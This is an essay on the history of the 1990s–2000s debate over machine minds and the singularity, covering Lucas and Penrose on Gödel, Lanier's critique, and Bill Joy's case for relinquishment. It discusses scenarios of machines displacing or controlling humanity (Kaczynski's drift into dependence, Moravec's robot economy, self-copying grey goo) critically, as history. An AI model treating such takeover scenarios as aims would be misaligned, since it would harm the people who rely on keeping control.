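Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent system that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, it would prove something false. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, which makes the sentence true.

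In 1961, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that the mind is not a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning. A computer that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system, so there is a true sentence it cannot produce. A person can see that this sentence is true, so the person's mind is not that computer. An engineer could add the missing sentence to the program, but the result would be a different computer with a new missing sentence, and the same argument would apply to it.

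However, a person can see that the sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that if the mind is a program, it may be so complex that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence. Another critic, Whiteley, proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this hardly shows that everyone else has a superior kind of mind. Lucas replied to the worry about consistency by saying that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy, and usually correct the error when they notice it.

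Penrose knew of such objections and argued more carefully. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two arguments in *Shadows of the Mind*. In the first, Penrose reasoned that people whose mathematical thinking followed a formal system would recognise its axioms as true and its rules as valid. They would then know that the system was sound (that it proves only truths), which Gödel's theorem rules out. Chalmers replied that a program need not consist of neat axioms and rules. It might simulate an entire brain and eventually answer yes or no to a given statement, and nobody could tell by inspecting the program that its answers were always right.

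Chalmers thought Penrose's second argument was better and that most commentators had missed it. Suppose a mathematician knows that her reasoning follows some formal system *F*. She is sure that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that *F* is sound. If she adds the true statement "I am *F*", she gets a larger system, *F*′, which must also be sound. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. But a mathematician who knows she follows *F* is equivalent to *F*′, which can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that she cannot be a formal system.

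Chalmers traced the mistake to the step where she is sure of her own soundness. He showed, with help from Daryl McCullough, that this certainty produces a contradiction by itself. Write *B*(*X*) for "she believes *X*", and construct a sentence *G* that is true exactly when she doesn't believe it:

*G* ↔ not *B*(*G*).

The argument concerns a reasoner and a sentence *G* that is true exactly when she does not believe it. If she believed *G*, she would notice that she believed it, and this would contradict *G*. She can work that out herself, so if she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe *G*. She can then see that *G* is true, so she believes it and has contradicted herself. The proof needs only some arithmetic and ordinary reasoning about one's own beliefs. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the assumption that the reasoner is a computer, but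 it arises whether or not she is one, because it comes from her certainty that her beliefs are consistent.

Penrose also proposed that consciousness comes from quantum-gravity effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Chalmers could not see why quantum processes should produce experience any more than computation should.

AI researchers were also unimpressed by Penrose's argument. Drew McDermott (1995) of Yale called his review *Penrose is Wrong*. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", pointed out that a robot could construct Gödel sentences too, either for an earlier version of itself or for whoever was arguing with it. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) suspected that Penrose found human reasoning more powerful because he allowed people methods that he denied to programs. People can, for instance, reason about whole theories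 and accept the simplest explanation until a better one turns up. McCarthy saw no reason a program couldn't do both.

Penrose's argument, unlike Searle's, was about what computers can do, so the famous open problems in mathematics that AI systems had solved by 2026 are directly relevant to it. They do not strictly refute him. He claimed that no program could capture everything human mathematicians might come to know, which still allows a program to prove any particular theorem. But anyone who expected Gödel's theorem to keep computers from surpassing mathematicians at solving problems was wrong. Even if Penrose was right about computers, an engineer could still try to build a mind using whatever physics Penrose thought the brain uses.

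### Lanier on bad software

Lanier accepted that hardware would keep improving, but he didn't think software would improve with it. In the autumn of 2000 he posted *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debated one another. In it he attacked a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism" and said was common among his friends in computing. They believed that people are only patterns of information, that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and that computers would overwhelm humanity at a moment of "criticality" in about 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*, *Wired* published the manifesto that December.

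Lanier thought software followed a reverse Moore's law, becoming slower and more bloated as processors became faster. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight. One reason is that the work in many tasks grows faster than the amount of data. A program that compares every file with every other does four times as much work when the number of files doubles, so the job takes twice as long even on a processor twice as fast. After ten doublings of both files and speed, it takes about a thousand times as long.

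Lanier gave other reasons for doubt. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so data had to queue. Programmers had to build on old code that others had written for other purposes, and small incompatibilities multiplied. He also complained that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends", so one small error can stop a whole program. Vinge expressed a similar worry in his half-joking Counterpoint to Moore's law.

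A runaway in machine intelligence needs a program good enough to improve itself, but Lanier wrote that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write one. Some of his colleagues hoped that software would evolve by itself, or that a neural network would become intelligent once it was large and fast enough. He replied that in every known example, the parts of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. For example, germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

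If hardware kept improving and software did not, Lanier expected almost everyone to end up maintaining computers, on "a planet of helpdesks". He saw one advantage in bad software, which was that it would also make new plagues hard to design. He himself feared inequality, because near-immortality would be expensive if software stayed bad, and the very rich might become almost a separate species.

Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit the curve he wanted. Dinosaurs had grown ever larger in a kind of arms race, Lanier wrote, and a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. In 1966 *Time* magazine had predicted that nobody in America would have to work for a living by 2000. Lanier also remembered the 1960s as a time when moral progress seemed to be speeding up towards a singularity in about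 1969. Kurzweil replied that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas more computing per dollar is always an advantage. This advantage explains why people keep trying to build better computers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

Several people who answered Lanier on Edge thought he had misjudged bad software. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quoted from two replies on an email list of humanities scholars. George Dyson, a historian of technology, recalled that von Neumann had written in the 1950s about building reliable organisms from unreliable parts. Dyson thought it made no difference whether the hardware or the code was unreliable, and that a world full of crashing, half-compatible programs would push computing towards the fault-tolerant methods that living cells use.

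The philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed that Lanier seemed to complain both that the totalists' dream was impossible and that it might come true. He thought the most sensible reading was that the totalists were wrong but might create something evil by trying. He also warned Lanier that his biggest admirers would be people who understood almost nothing about computers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean" because Lanier had said he left computers out of his "circle of empathy", the set of things that deserve moral concern, partly on faith.

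Kurzweil answered in July 2001 that Lanier had an engineer's pessimism and was too absorbed in daily frustrations to see how quickly the field was moving. He knew of no aeroplane crash caused by automatic landing software. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition program knew 1,000 words, and by 2001 a $50 program knew 100,000. Vocabulary per dollar had therefore grown 10,000-fold in 16 years, doubling every 14 months. But Kurzweil estimated that programming productivity as a whole doubled only about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled every year. Over thirty years, those rates give a 32-fold gain in programming and a billion-fold gain in hardware, so he had conceded much of Lanier's point.

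Kurzweil thought that, besides copying the brain, programmers could use neural networks and other self-organising methods to make software more complex without making it more brittle. He estimated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and took this as evidence that a brain doesn't need an enormous program.

Lanier has turned out to be mostly wrong on this question. He was right that nobody would write a thinking program line by line. But very large neural networks worked, and they are close to the possibility he had dismissed. They now write software, including long programs that would take a skilled person days. Ordinary software still crashes and still seems to use all the memory it can get.

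One of Lanier's arguments has lasted better. He pointed out that a machine can also pass the Turing test if the judge becomes less intelligent. His example was Americans who borrow money they don't need because a simple credit-rating program rewards it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. That result may reflect the judges' habits as well as the machine's ability. The argument doesn't apply to a mathematical proof that a computer has checked, because the proof doesn't have to impress a human judge.

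### Who would pay, and who had been wrong before

On 19 October 2000 Carnegie Mellon University opened a new computer centre with a one-day conference on whether computers would help or hinder efforts to build a good world by 2050. The centre is named after the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and Simon spoke at the conference. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes most of the panel as "true believers". Kurzweil and Moravec repeated their forecasts of human-level machines and home robots.

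Raj Reddy, the founder of the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. He did not think society would "invest billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human capabilities". He still expected storage to become so cheap that a record of everything a person said and did from birth to death would cost less than a pizza, and he thought people might use such a record to converse with their great-great-grandchildren.

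Reddy's doubt about spending proved wrong. In 2025 alone, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company spent more than $300 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI, though most of the money went on data centres instead of robots. Companies raised their spending step by step, because each new system attracted customers and because they feared falling behind their rivals, as Vinge had expected. Reddy had spoken as if society would have to approve one huge purchase.

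David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, doubted that the mind is like software, because a program can be moved from one computer to another but a mind can't be moved to another person's brain. He said that a computer would not think until someone worked out how to make it hallucinate, because he believed that thinking also involves emotions, dreams and physical sensation. Engineers now use "hallucinate" in a different sense, to describe a language model making up facts. In 2026, AI systems solve very hard problems, though no one has deliberately given them emotions or dreams. Gelernter could still say that they don't really think, but his doubt would then be about their inner life, like Searle's, rather than their abilities.

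Scientific American's reporter noticed that nobody at the conference considered whether truly intelligent machines might not appear. The reporter pointed out that Simon had predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work humans can do, yet a student could probably still earn a doctorate for a robot that stacked plates in a dishwasher. Simon told the audience that people should make the future instead of predicting it. He did predict that robots would one day beat humans at football, but this didn't worry him because people had kept playing chess after Deep Blue.

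Simon's failed 1965 forecast was a good reason to distrust dates from AI researchers, but it was weaker evidence that the event would never happen. In the late 1950s, he and Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That came true after about forty years. If the 1965 forecast also took four times as long as predicted, machines would be able to do all human work in 2045, though one chess forecast is far too little evidence for a date.

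The journalist John Horgan made a different historical argument in *The End of Science* (1996). He thought scientists had already made most of the great discoveries and would spend the future filling in details and finding applications. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, he described science as having social, economic and physical limits. His book also discussed the limits of human intelligence. An obvious objection is that superhuman machines might not share those limits. Horgan discussed Moravec and others who speculated about such minds in a chapter on "machine science", which he also called "scientific theology".

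Horgan made an exception for the mind. In *A Talk by John Horgan*, he called it by far the most open frontier in science, mainly because it was still so mysterious. He noted that Prozac treated depression no better on average than much older drugs. His point counts against Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain, but it doesn't rule out building a machine without understanding the brain, as developers eventually did. The many AI results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with an end of discovery in that field, though Horgan wrote mostly about the natural sciences.

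### What AI researchers expected

The best-known polls of AI researchers come from before and after these years. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 AI and computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence, and most thought at least twenty years. In 2006 the organisers of a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked participants when computers could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". The wording may have made them seem more sceptical than they were, because someone who agreed with Searle could answer "never" and still expect computers to outperform people at every job.

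The evidence for the years between consists mostly of individual statements. McCarthy wrote in 1995 that AI was making "definite progress on difficult scientific problems" and needed no new physics, but he did not say how long it would take. In a Q&A on his website, he wrote that most AI researchers thought human-level intelligence would require fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive. Lanier, who disliked the prevailing view, said that most of his colleagues took it for granted that a computer could be conscious and had stopped arguing about it. He noticed that the people who talked about a transformation within a few decades tended to be technologists, not natural scientists.

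The typical AI researcher probably thought that human-level machines were possible but distant, or that nobody could sensibly predict when they would arrive. Experienced researchers could also misjudge how such machines would be built. McCarthy described robots whose knowledge consisted entirely of sentences in mathematical logic, but the systems that later transformed AI were neural networks.

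## What did Bill Joy argue in 2000?

Bill Joy believed the forecasts that Searle and Lanier attacked. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would soon allow a small group, or even one person, to cause destruction on a scale that only governments had managed before. The only realistic protection he saw was *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies and the search for the knowledge behind them. Joy never used the word "singularity" or mentioned Vinge in the essay, though people usually remember it as a reply to the singularity.

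The warning drew attention because of Joy's standing in the computer industry. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had led work on a version of the Unix operating system that became a standard in universities. He co-founded Sun Microsystems in 1982 and later worked on the Java programming language. Dixon (2000) noted in *Manifest Technology* that *Fortune* magazine had called him "The Edison of the Internet". Markoff (2000) pointed out in *The New York Times* that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

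### A conversation in a hotel bar

In the autumn of 1998, Joy and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference and met afterwards in the hotel bar (at Lake Tahoe, according to Kurzweil in *The 21st Century*). Joy was sitting with Searle, who had just shared a panel with Kurzweil, and Kurzweil and Searle resumed their argument. Kurzweil said that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Searle said they couldn't, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always taken such talk for science fiction, but hearing it from an inventor he respected shook him, and Searle's objection did not reassure him.

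Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published. A long quotation in it troubled Joy most, and readers learned only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski had written it. Kaczynski was the Unabomber, a former mathematician whose bombs had killed three people and injured many others, including Joy's friend David Gelernter. The quotation comes from the manifesto that The Washington Post (1995) had printed in the hope of ending his attacks.

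In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and he considers two outcomes. In the first, people let the machines make their own decisions. People hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for anyone else to run and switching the machines off would be suicide. This can happen without people deliberately surrendering power or the machines seizing it. In the second, people keep control, but it belongs to a tiny elite that no longer needs anybody else's labour. That elite might exterminate everyone else if it is ruthless or, if it is kinder, keep them healthy and occupied and alter their minds so that they don't object to living like domestic animals.

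Kaczynski's account of people drifting into dependence on machines is more convincing than most stories of a robot revolt, because no machine has to be hostile and each step looks sensible. But people can depend on machines without being ruled by them. A large city can't switch off its electricity for a month without many deaths, yet people still decide how to run the grid. Kaczynski's conclusion also requires that people lose the ability to judge the machines' decisions, and he gave little argument that they would.

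Joy called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but saw some merit in his reasoning, though he did not share the conclusion. A few paragraphs after the passage Joy quoted, Kaczynski wrote that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system", and elsewhere he wanted factories destroyed and technical books burned. He thought modern technology was so tightly connected that anyone who kept some of it would end up keeping most of it. Joy's relinquishment meant giving up the dangerous parts and keeping the rest, which is possible only if Kaczynski was wrong about this.

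Joy began showing friends the passage in Kurzweil's book and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it. He flew to Los Angeles to discuss it with Danny Hillis, co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Like Searle, Hillis did little to reassure him.

### Three different fears

Joy feared that intelligent machines would replace people, that people would lose their humanity by moving into machines, and that an accident or attack would release something that copies itself. He moved freely between these fears.

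Joy relied on Moravec's *Robot* for the argument that robots could replace people. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which disappeared after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought taxes on the robots' output might support people for a long time. The comparison with marsupials is rough because people can own property, so someone with shares in the robot companies might grow rich, while someone with only their labor to sell would be in trouble.

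Joy worried that the result of uploading would not be human "in any sense that we understand". He said little to support this, though he could have used Searle's argument to support it.

Joy's example of an attack came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and makes a disease that kills selectively. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician. His example of an accident was *grey goo*, the nickname for tiny machines that escape and copy themselves until they consume the living world.

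Joy's case for relinquishment rests mainly on the fear of an accident or attack. He stressed the danger of a plague or grey goo most, and either could happen without a singularity. By contrast, Moravec's robots could displace people through ordinary business, without anyone committing a crime, and anyone who uploaded would presumably have chosen to.

Joy came close to the idea of the singularity in places. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, the last year of Vinge's window, and that it would be a small step from there to robots making "evolved copies" of themselves. That resembles Good's machine, but Joy did not argue that the process would run away or claim that the future was unknowable. He thought he could foresee it well enough to want to change it. Some readers made the connection anyway. On SL4, Yudkowsky's email list, a software executive responded to a newspaper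 report of the essay by proposing a future of "Vinge-style" automation.

### The argument for relinquishment

Joy did not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can produce things that copy themselves.
2. Using them takes knowledge more than rare materials or large factories.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, and it is hard to separate the safe uses from the dangerous ones.
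4. Small groups, or even individuals, could therefore do vast harm.
5. Neither escaping into space nor building defensive shields would protect humanity.
6. Relinquishment is therefore the only realistic choice.

*Self-copying.* A bomb explodes once, Joy wrote, but one self-copying machine can become many. Suppose such a machine weighs about as much as a bacterium, 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, and copies itself every hour. All living things together weigh very roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms. That is 10³⁰ times as much, or about 100 doublings, so the machines would outweigh all life in

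100 doublings × 1 hour = 100 hours,

or just over four days. Drexler had warned, in a passage that Joy quoted, that tough artificial bacteria might reduce the living world to dust in days. Real bacteria can double faster than once an hour, and they have not eaten the world because they run short of food and other organisms attack them. A machine would have to overcome those limits too.

The premise is plainly true of germs, but it remains speculation for nanotechnology because nobody has built a nanomachine that can make another from raw materials. Joy mentioned a small protein that helps to produce copies of itself, and thought self-replication might be more common and harder to control than people had assumed. But that protein only joins two ready-made pieces that a chemist has to supply. Joy was least worried about copying inside computers, which he thought could at worst disable a machine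 or bring down a network. This now looks like a mistake, because the most advanced AI systems of 2026 are programs, which are much easier to copy than robots.

Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, and a government can guard both. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would remove this obstacle because people would need only knowledge to use them destructively. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He was partly right about biology. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA they had ordered by post. However, they were trained virologists in an equipped laboratory, and people without their skills could not do the same just by reading the sequence.

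Altering a virus to make a vaccine takes much the same equipment as altering it to make a weapon. Joy did not want to abandon genetic engineering, and thought that golden rice, modified to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. He was right that helpful and harmful uses are hard to separate, but this makes his own remedy harder to carry out. His point is also uncomfortably close to Kaczynski's view that people can't keep only the technology they like.

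*Small groups.* Joy told Joel Garreau of *The Washington Post*, in an interview that Atlee (2000), in *Are we awake yet?*, reprinted, that he feared "one crazy person doing something very bad". The danger depends heavily on how many people have the means. If *N* people could cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, the risk for that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

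Joy cared so much about how widely the knowledge had spread because the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of people who have the means to cause one, even if the average person is no more dangerous than before. He gave no figures, but suppose each person with the means has a one in a hundred million chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The risk over fifty years is then about 0.05 per cent if a thousand people have the means, and about 39 per cent if a million do.

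The calculation assumes that attackers succeed, but they often fail. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. In 2001 anthrax in the American post killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a single scientist at an army laboratory had sent it. That case fits Joy's warning about individuals better, though the scientist had the expert training and government laboratory that Joy thought attackers would no longer need.

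Joy rejected a rapid move into space as an escape because most people would stay behind and those who left would probably take their problems with them. This is reasonable, but a settlement could still save the species if it were independent and far enough away. Vinge later recommended settlements for that reason.

Joy's case against shields was weaker. He compared them to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s plan to stop Soviet missiles. Arthur C. Clarke had called the idea that it could protect a whole country nonsense. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the Earth, but Joy answered that it might attack the living world by mistake, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He extended his conclusion to genetics and robotics, saying that any shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they defended against. That is hard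 to believe of vaccines, which have saved far more people than they have harmed.

Whether attack is easier than defence has to be worked out separately for each technology. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* lists as an open question how much harder it would be to design a reliable global defence than a nanomachine that can survive and reproduce in the wild. When Joy asked the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle whether biological weapons favour attackers or defenders, Merkle replied, "I'm not sure," according to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*.

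Joy concluded that relinquishment was the only choice left after ruling out the alternatives, but this reasoning works only if he had considered them all. He paid little attention to partial measures, such as licensing laboratories, screening orders for dangerous DNA, or developing defences before the technologies they are meant to stop. None of these offers complete safety, but neither does relinquishment unless everyone obeys. His premises show that the danger deserves a serious response, but not that relinquishment would work best.

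### Why he thought computers would be powerful enough by 2030

Joy had helped design three families of microprocessors, and until 1999 he expected Moore's law to run into physical limits in about 2010. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that *molecular electronics*, which uses single molecules as transistors, had become practical. Joy then expected progress to continue at the old rate for another thirty years. He predicted that by 2030 manufacturers would be selling machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a gain of 20 doublings, or one every 18 months.

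The same news revived his fear of nanotechnology. He had read Drexler in the 1980s, but physicists had since persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work soon, if at all. He now thought the breakthrough to machines that assemble things molecule by molecule was "quite likely within the next 20 years", and he expected molecular electronics to be making a great deal of money before 2010.

Neither forecast came true. Chipmakers never switched to single molecules, the technology that had changed Joy's mind, and in 2026 they still make transistors from silicon by refining the kind of process he expected them to abandon. Joy was right that progress would not stop in 2010, but computing power has grown more slowly than he predicted. At one doubling every 22 months, roughly the pace since 1997, it would increase about 84,000 times in thirty years.

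Faster hardware alone could not produce the intelligent robots Joy wrote about. He admitted that he had never felt he was designing a thinking machine, because software was so fragile. He argued from this experience that the future would probably turn out worse than its designers hoped. Later that year, Lanier took the same fragility as a reason to think intelligent machines would not arrive. Both could be partly right, since software might be capable enough for people to put it in charge of important things but still too unreliable to trust.

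### The estimates he borrowed

Joy took his estimates of the risk of extinction from others. He quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving but added that people had always accused him of optimism. For comparison, Joy cited a calculation made before the first atomic test, which put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, or 1/100,000 of Leslie's figure.

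Joy left out the period that Leslie's estimate covered. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a 1996 review of Leslie's book in Times Higher Education, quotes him as putting the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at perhaps as high as 70 per cent. If the remaining 30 per cent risk were spread evenly, which Leslie did not say it was, it would come to about 7 per cent per century, or 2 per cent over the thirty years up to 2030. Leslie did not predict a 30 per cent chance of disaster within Joy's lifetime.

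Much of the 30 per cent also has nothing to do with technology. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction over five centuries at about 5 per cent, based on actual dangers from nuclear war to pollution. He raised it to 40 per cent because of the *doomsday argument*, devised by the cosmologist Brandon Carter. People alive today make up around a tenth of everyone who will ever have lived if humanity dies out soon, but perhaps only one in 10,000 if it lasts for many more centuries. Being alive now is therefore much less surprising if the end is near, and Leslie took this as evidence that it is.

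By the usual rule for updating probabilities, going from 5 to 40 per cent means treating the evidence as about 13 times likelier if doom is near:

(0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 13.

Leslie's own example compares a tenth with one in 10,000, which would give a factor of 1,000 and raise the risk to 98 per cent. He had evidently discounted the argument heavily, so his final estimate depended a good deal on his judgment. Bostrom called the argument "highly controversial" and thought it was a mistake to apply it to humanity's actual situation.

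Joy wrote in a note that the risk would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the doomsday argument, which implies that Leslie's 30 per cent estimate did not already include it. But Bostrom (2009) describes the estimate as partly based on that argument. Leslie also disagreed with Joy about the danger itself, since he thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away.

Kurzweil's phrase is weaker evidence still, because it is consistent with any risk below 50 per cent and Joy reported no reasoning behind it. Joy's case doesn't depend on these numbers, since even a small chance of extinction would justify a great deal of caution. Bostrom, who thought it misguided to put the risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent, made the same point about a risk of 1 per cent. But a small risk is a weaker reason to give up cures for disease, and Joy never tried to weigh the risk against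 the cures. He wrote instead that there is a limit to people's material needs, and that immortality is only one possible dream of a better world.

### The biological weapons model

Joy's model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. As Joy explained the reasoning, such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them does the hard work for its enemies. Most governments then accepted the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. Joy hoped that success with these treaties, and perhaps with abolishing nuclear weapons, would help people form a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

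The reasoning is good, and it applies to any weapon that is hard to invent and easy to copy. But the treaty is a less encouraging example than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have discovered the programme. The United States also gave up unusually little by renouncing biological weapons, since it still had nuclear weapons and had little commercial reason to make anthrax bombs.

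Joy expected verification to be difficult because forbidden GNR work would be very hard to tell from legitimate work. Inspectors would have to monitor companies as well as governments, in laboratories and on computer networks, on a scale no treaty had attempted. He expected resistance from people who valued their privacy and from companies with trade secrets. He suggested new intellectual property protections so that companies could open their work to inspection without losing it to rivals.

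Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to police themselves. They would take an oath like the one doctors take, refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, and expose colleagues who broke the rules, even at great personal sacrifice. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, had already called on all scientists to stop working on such weapons. An oath can delay a project that needs hundreds of experts, because some may refuse or talk, but it can't do much about the person Joy feared most, a lone attacker who needs no colleagues.

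The main difficulty with Joy's proposal is that the more easily one person could cause a disaster with a technology, the stronger the reason to give it up, but the harder it is to make sure that everyone has. Bostrom doubted that national laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology would make anyone safer if less scrupulous countries developed it anyway. Joy wanted to act before the knowledge existed, because ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied". He did not list the research he wanted to stop, but wrote that people might understand what to relinquish once they had agreed, as a species, on what they wanted.

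### Why 1945 had been simpler

Joy took his main historical warning from the atomic bomb. The physicists began work because they feared Hitler would get one first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who led them, argued for continuing because the new United Nations ought to know that such weapons existed. Joy thought the real reason was momentum, since the first test was almost ready. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the United States dropped the bomb because nobody had "the courage or the foresight to say no".

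Joy thought nuclear technology had been easier to control than genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well, and could keep the military part secret in national laboratories. Test explosions were hard to hide, and instruments could detect the radioactivity. GNR had none of these advantages. Joy also thought scientists' motives had changed. In 1945 they were working against a wartime enemy, but in 2000 he saw them driven by habit, profit and curiosity, which would not end with a war.

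Yet control failed even in the simpler case of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that people had to start earlier this time. He complained that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, had begun only in 1957, about 15 years too late. Someone could equally expect from the same history that relinquishment of GNR would fail, since the conditions were worse.

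Joy himself told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development, though he thought humanity could survive with "additional care". In the interview that Atlee reprinted, Garreau asked Joy how he personally would stop the dangerous work. Joy said that Sun had always struggled with being an ethical innovator and that its people were tool builders, then gave up on the answer, saying, "I'm trailing off here."

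## How did technologists and scientists answer Joy?

Most of the technologists who answered Joy agreed that some of the dangers he described were real, but very few accepted relinquishment. Kurzweil and Moravec, who shared his forecasts, thought that nobody could stop these technologies and that people would build defences as threats appeared. Others thought the forecasts were wrong. Two researchers connected with Xerox argued that Joy had failed to take society into account, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that the self-copying nanomachines Joy feared could not exist.

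### The Stanford symposium

Joy met his critics on 1 April 2000 at Stanford University, at a free symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Hofstadter organised it to examine the books that Kurzweil and Moravec had published the year before. The announcement, which the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000), described the two men's scenarios as "surrealistic" but said that their books were not the work of crackpots. Between 700 and 800 people came, according to an attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000).

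Besides Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and Merkle, the speakers included John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (a way of improving solutions by breeding the best ones), and John Koza, who used the same idea to evolve whole programs. Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel by inviting nobody who shared Searle's view that a mind needs a biological brain. He wanted to discuss what intelligent machines would mean for people, not whether they could be conscious. As a result, even the sceptics on stage mostly doubted the timetable.

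Kurzweil presented his forecasts of computing power. Holland replied that people understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without better theory. He compared the field to fusion power, which had taken five decades of work and billions of dollars. According to Craig Kaplan's notes, printed in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Holland also said that a lizard faces much more complicated problems than a chess or Go player does, and that software was not coming close to doubling in effectiveness every 18 months.

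Holland was wrong about theory, since engineers have since trained neural networks that they still only partly understand. His lizard example has held up better. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but ten years later no robot can look after itself outdoors as a lizard does.

Koza measured the problem in "brain-seconds". He reckoned that the brain has about 10¹² connections, each of which takes about a thousandth of a second to process a signal, so one second of brain activity comes to

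10¹² × 10³ = 10¹⁵ operations.

Koza's evolved programs began to match human results after one to three brain-seconds of computing. A brain-second is about 10^15 operations, which would take a personal computer of 2000 about 12 days at roughly a billion operations per second. Koza saw this as a huge barrier. Kurzweil answered that a program has to learn something only once, and anyone can then copy it.

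Both points were good. On Koza's scale, training GPT-3 took as many operations as a brain performs in nearly ten years, and nobody in 2000 could have afforded that. But OpenAI paid for the training once and then ran as many copies as it had customers for.

Kelly, the *Wired* editor who had interviewed Vinge, answered no to the symposium's question. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (The Technium), he argued that new species rarely replace old ones, because finding a new niche is much easier than taking an occupied one. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, he said, yet nobody feels threatened by it. The comparison works because a calculator does only one thing, and an accountant has more to fear from a machine that can do the whole job. Kelly also worked out that if people turned into robots by 2100, civilised humans would have lasted only 400 generations,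 the shortest run of any species. But he started counting at the first cities, 10,000 years ago, and the human species is about thirty times older.

### Could anyone stop?

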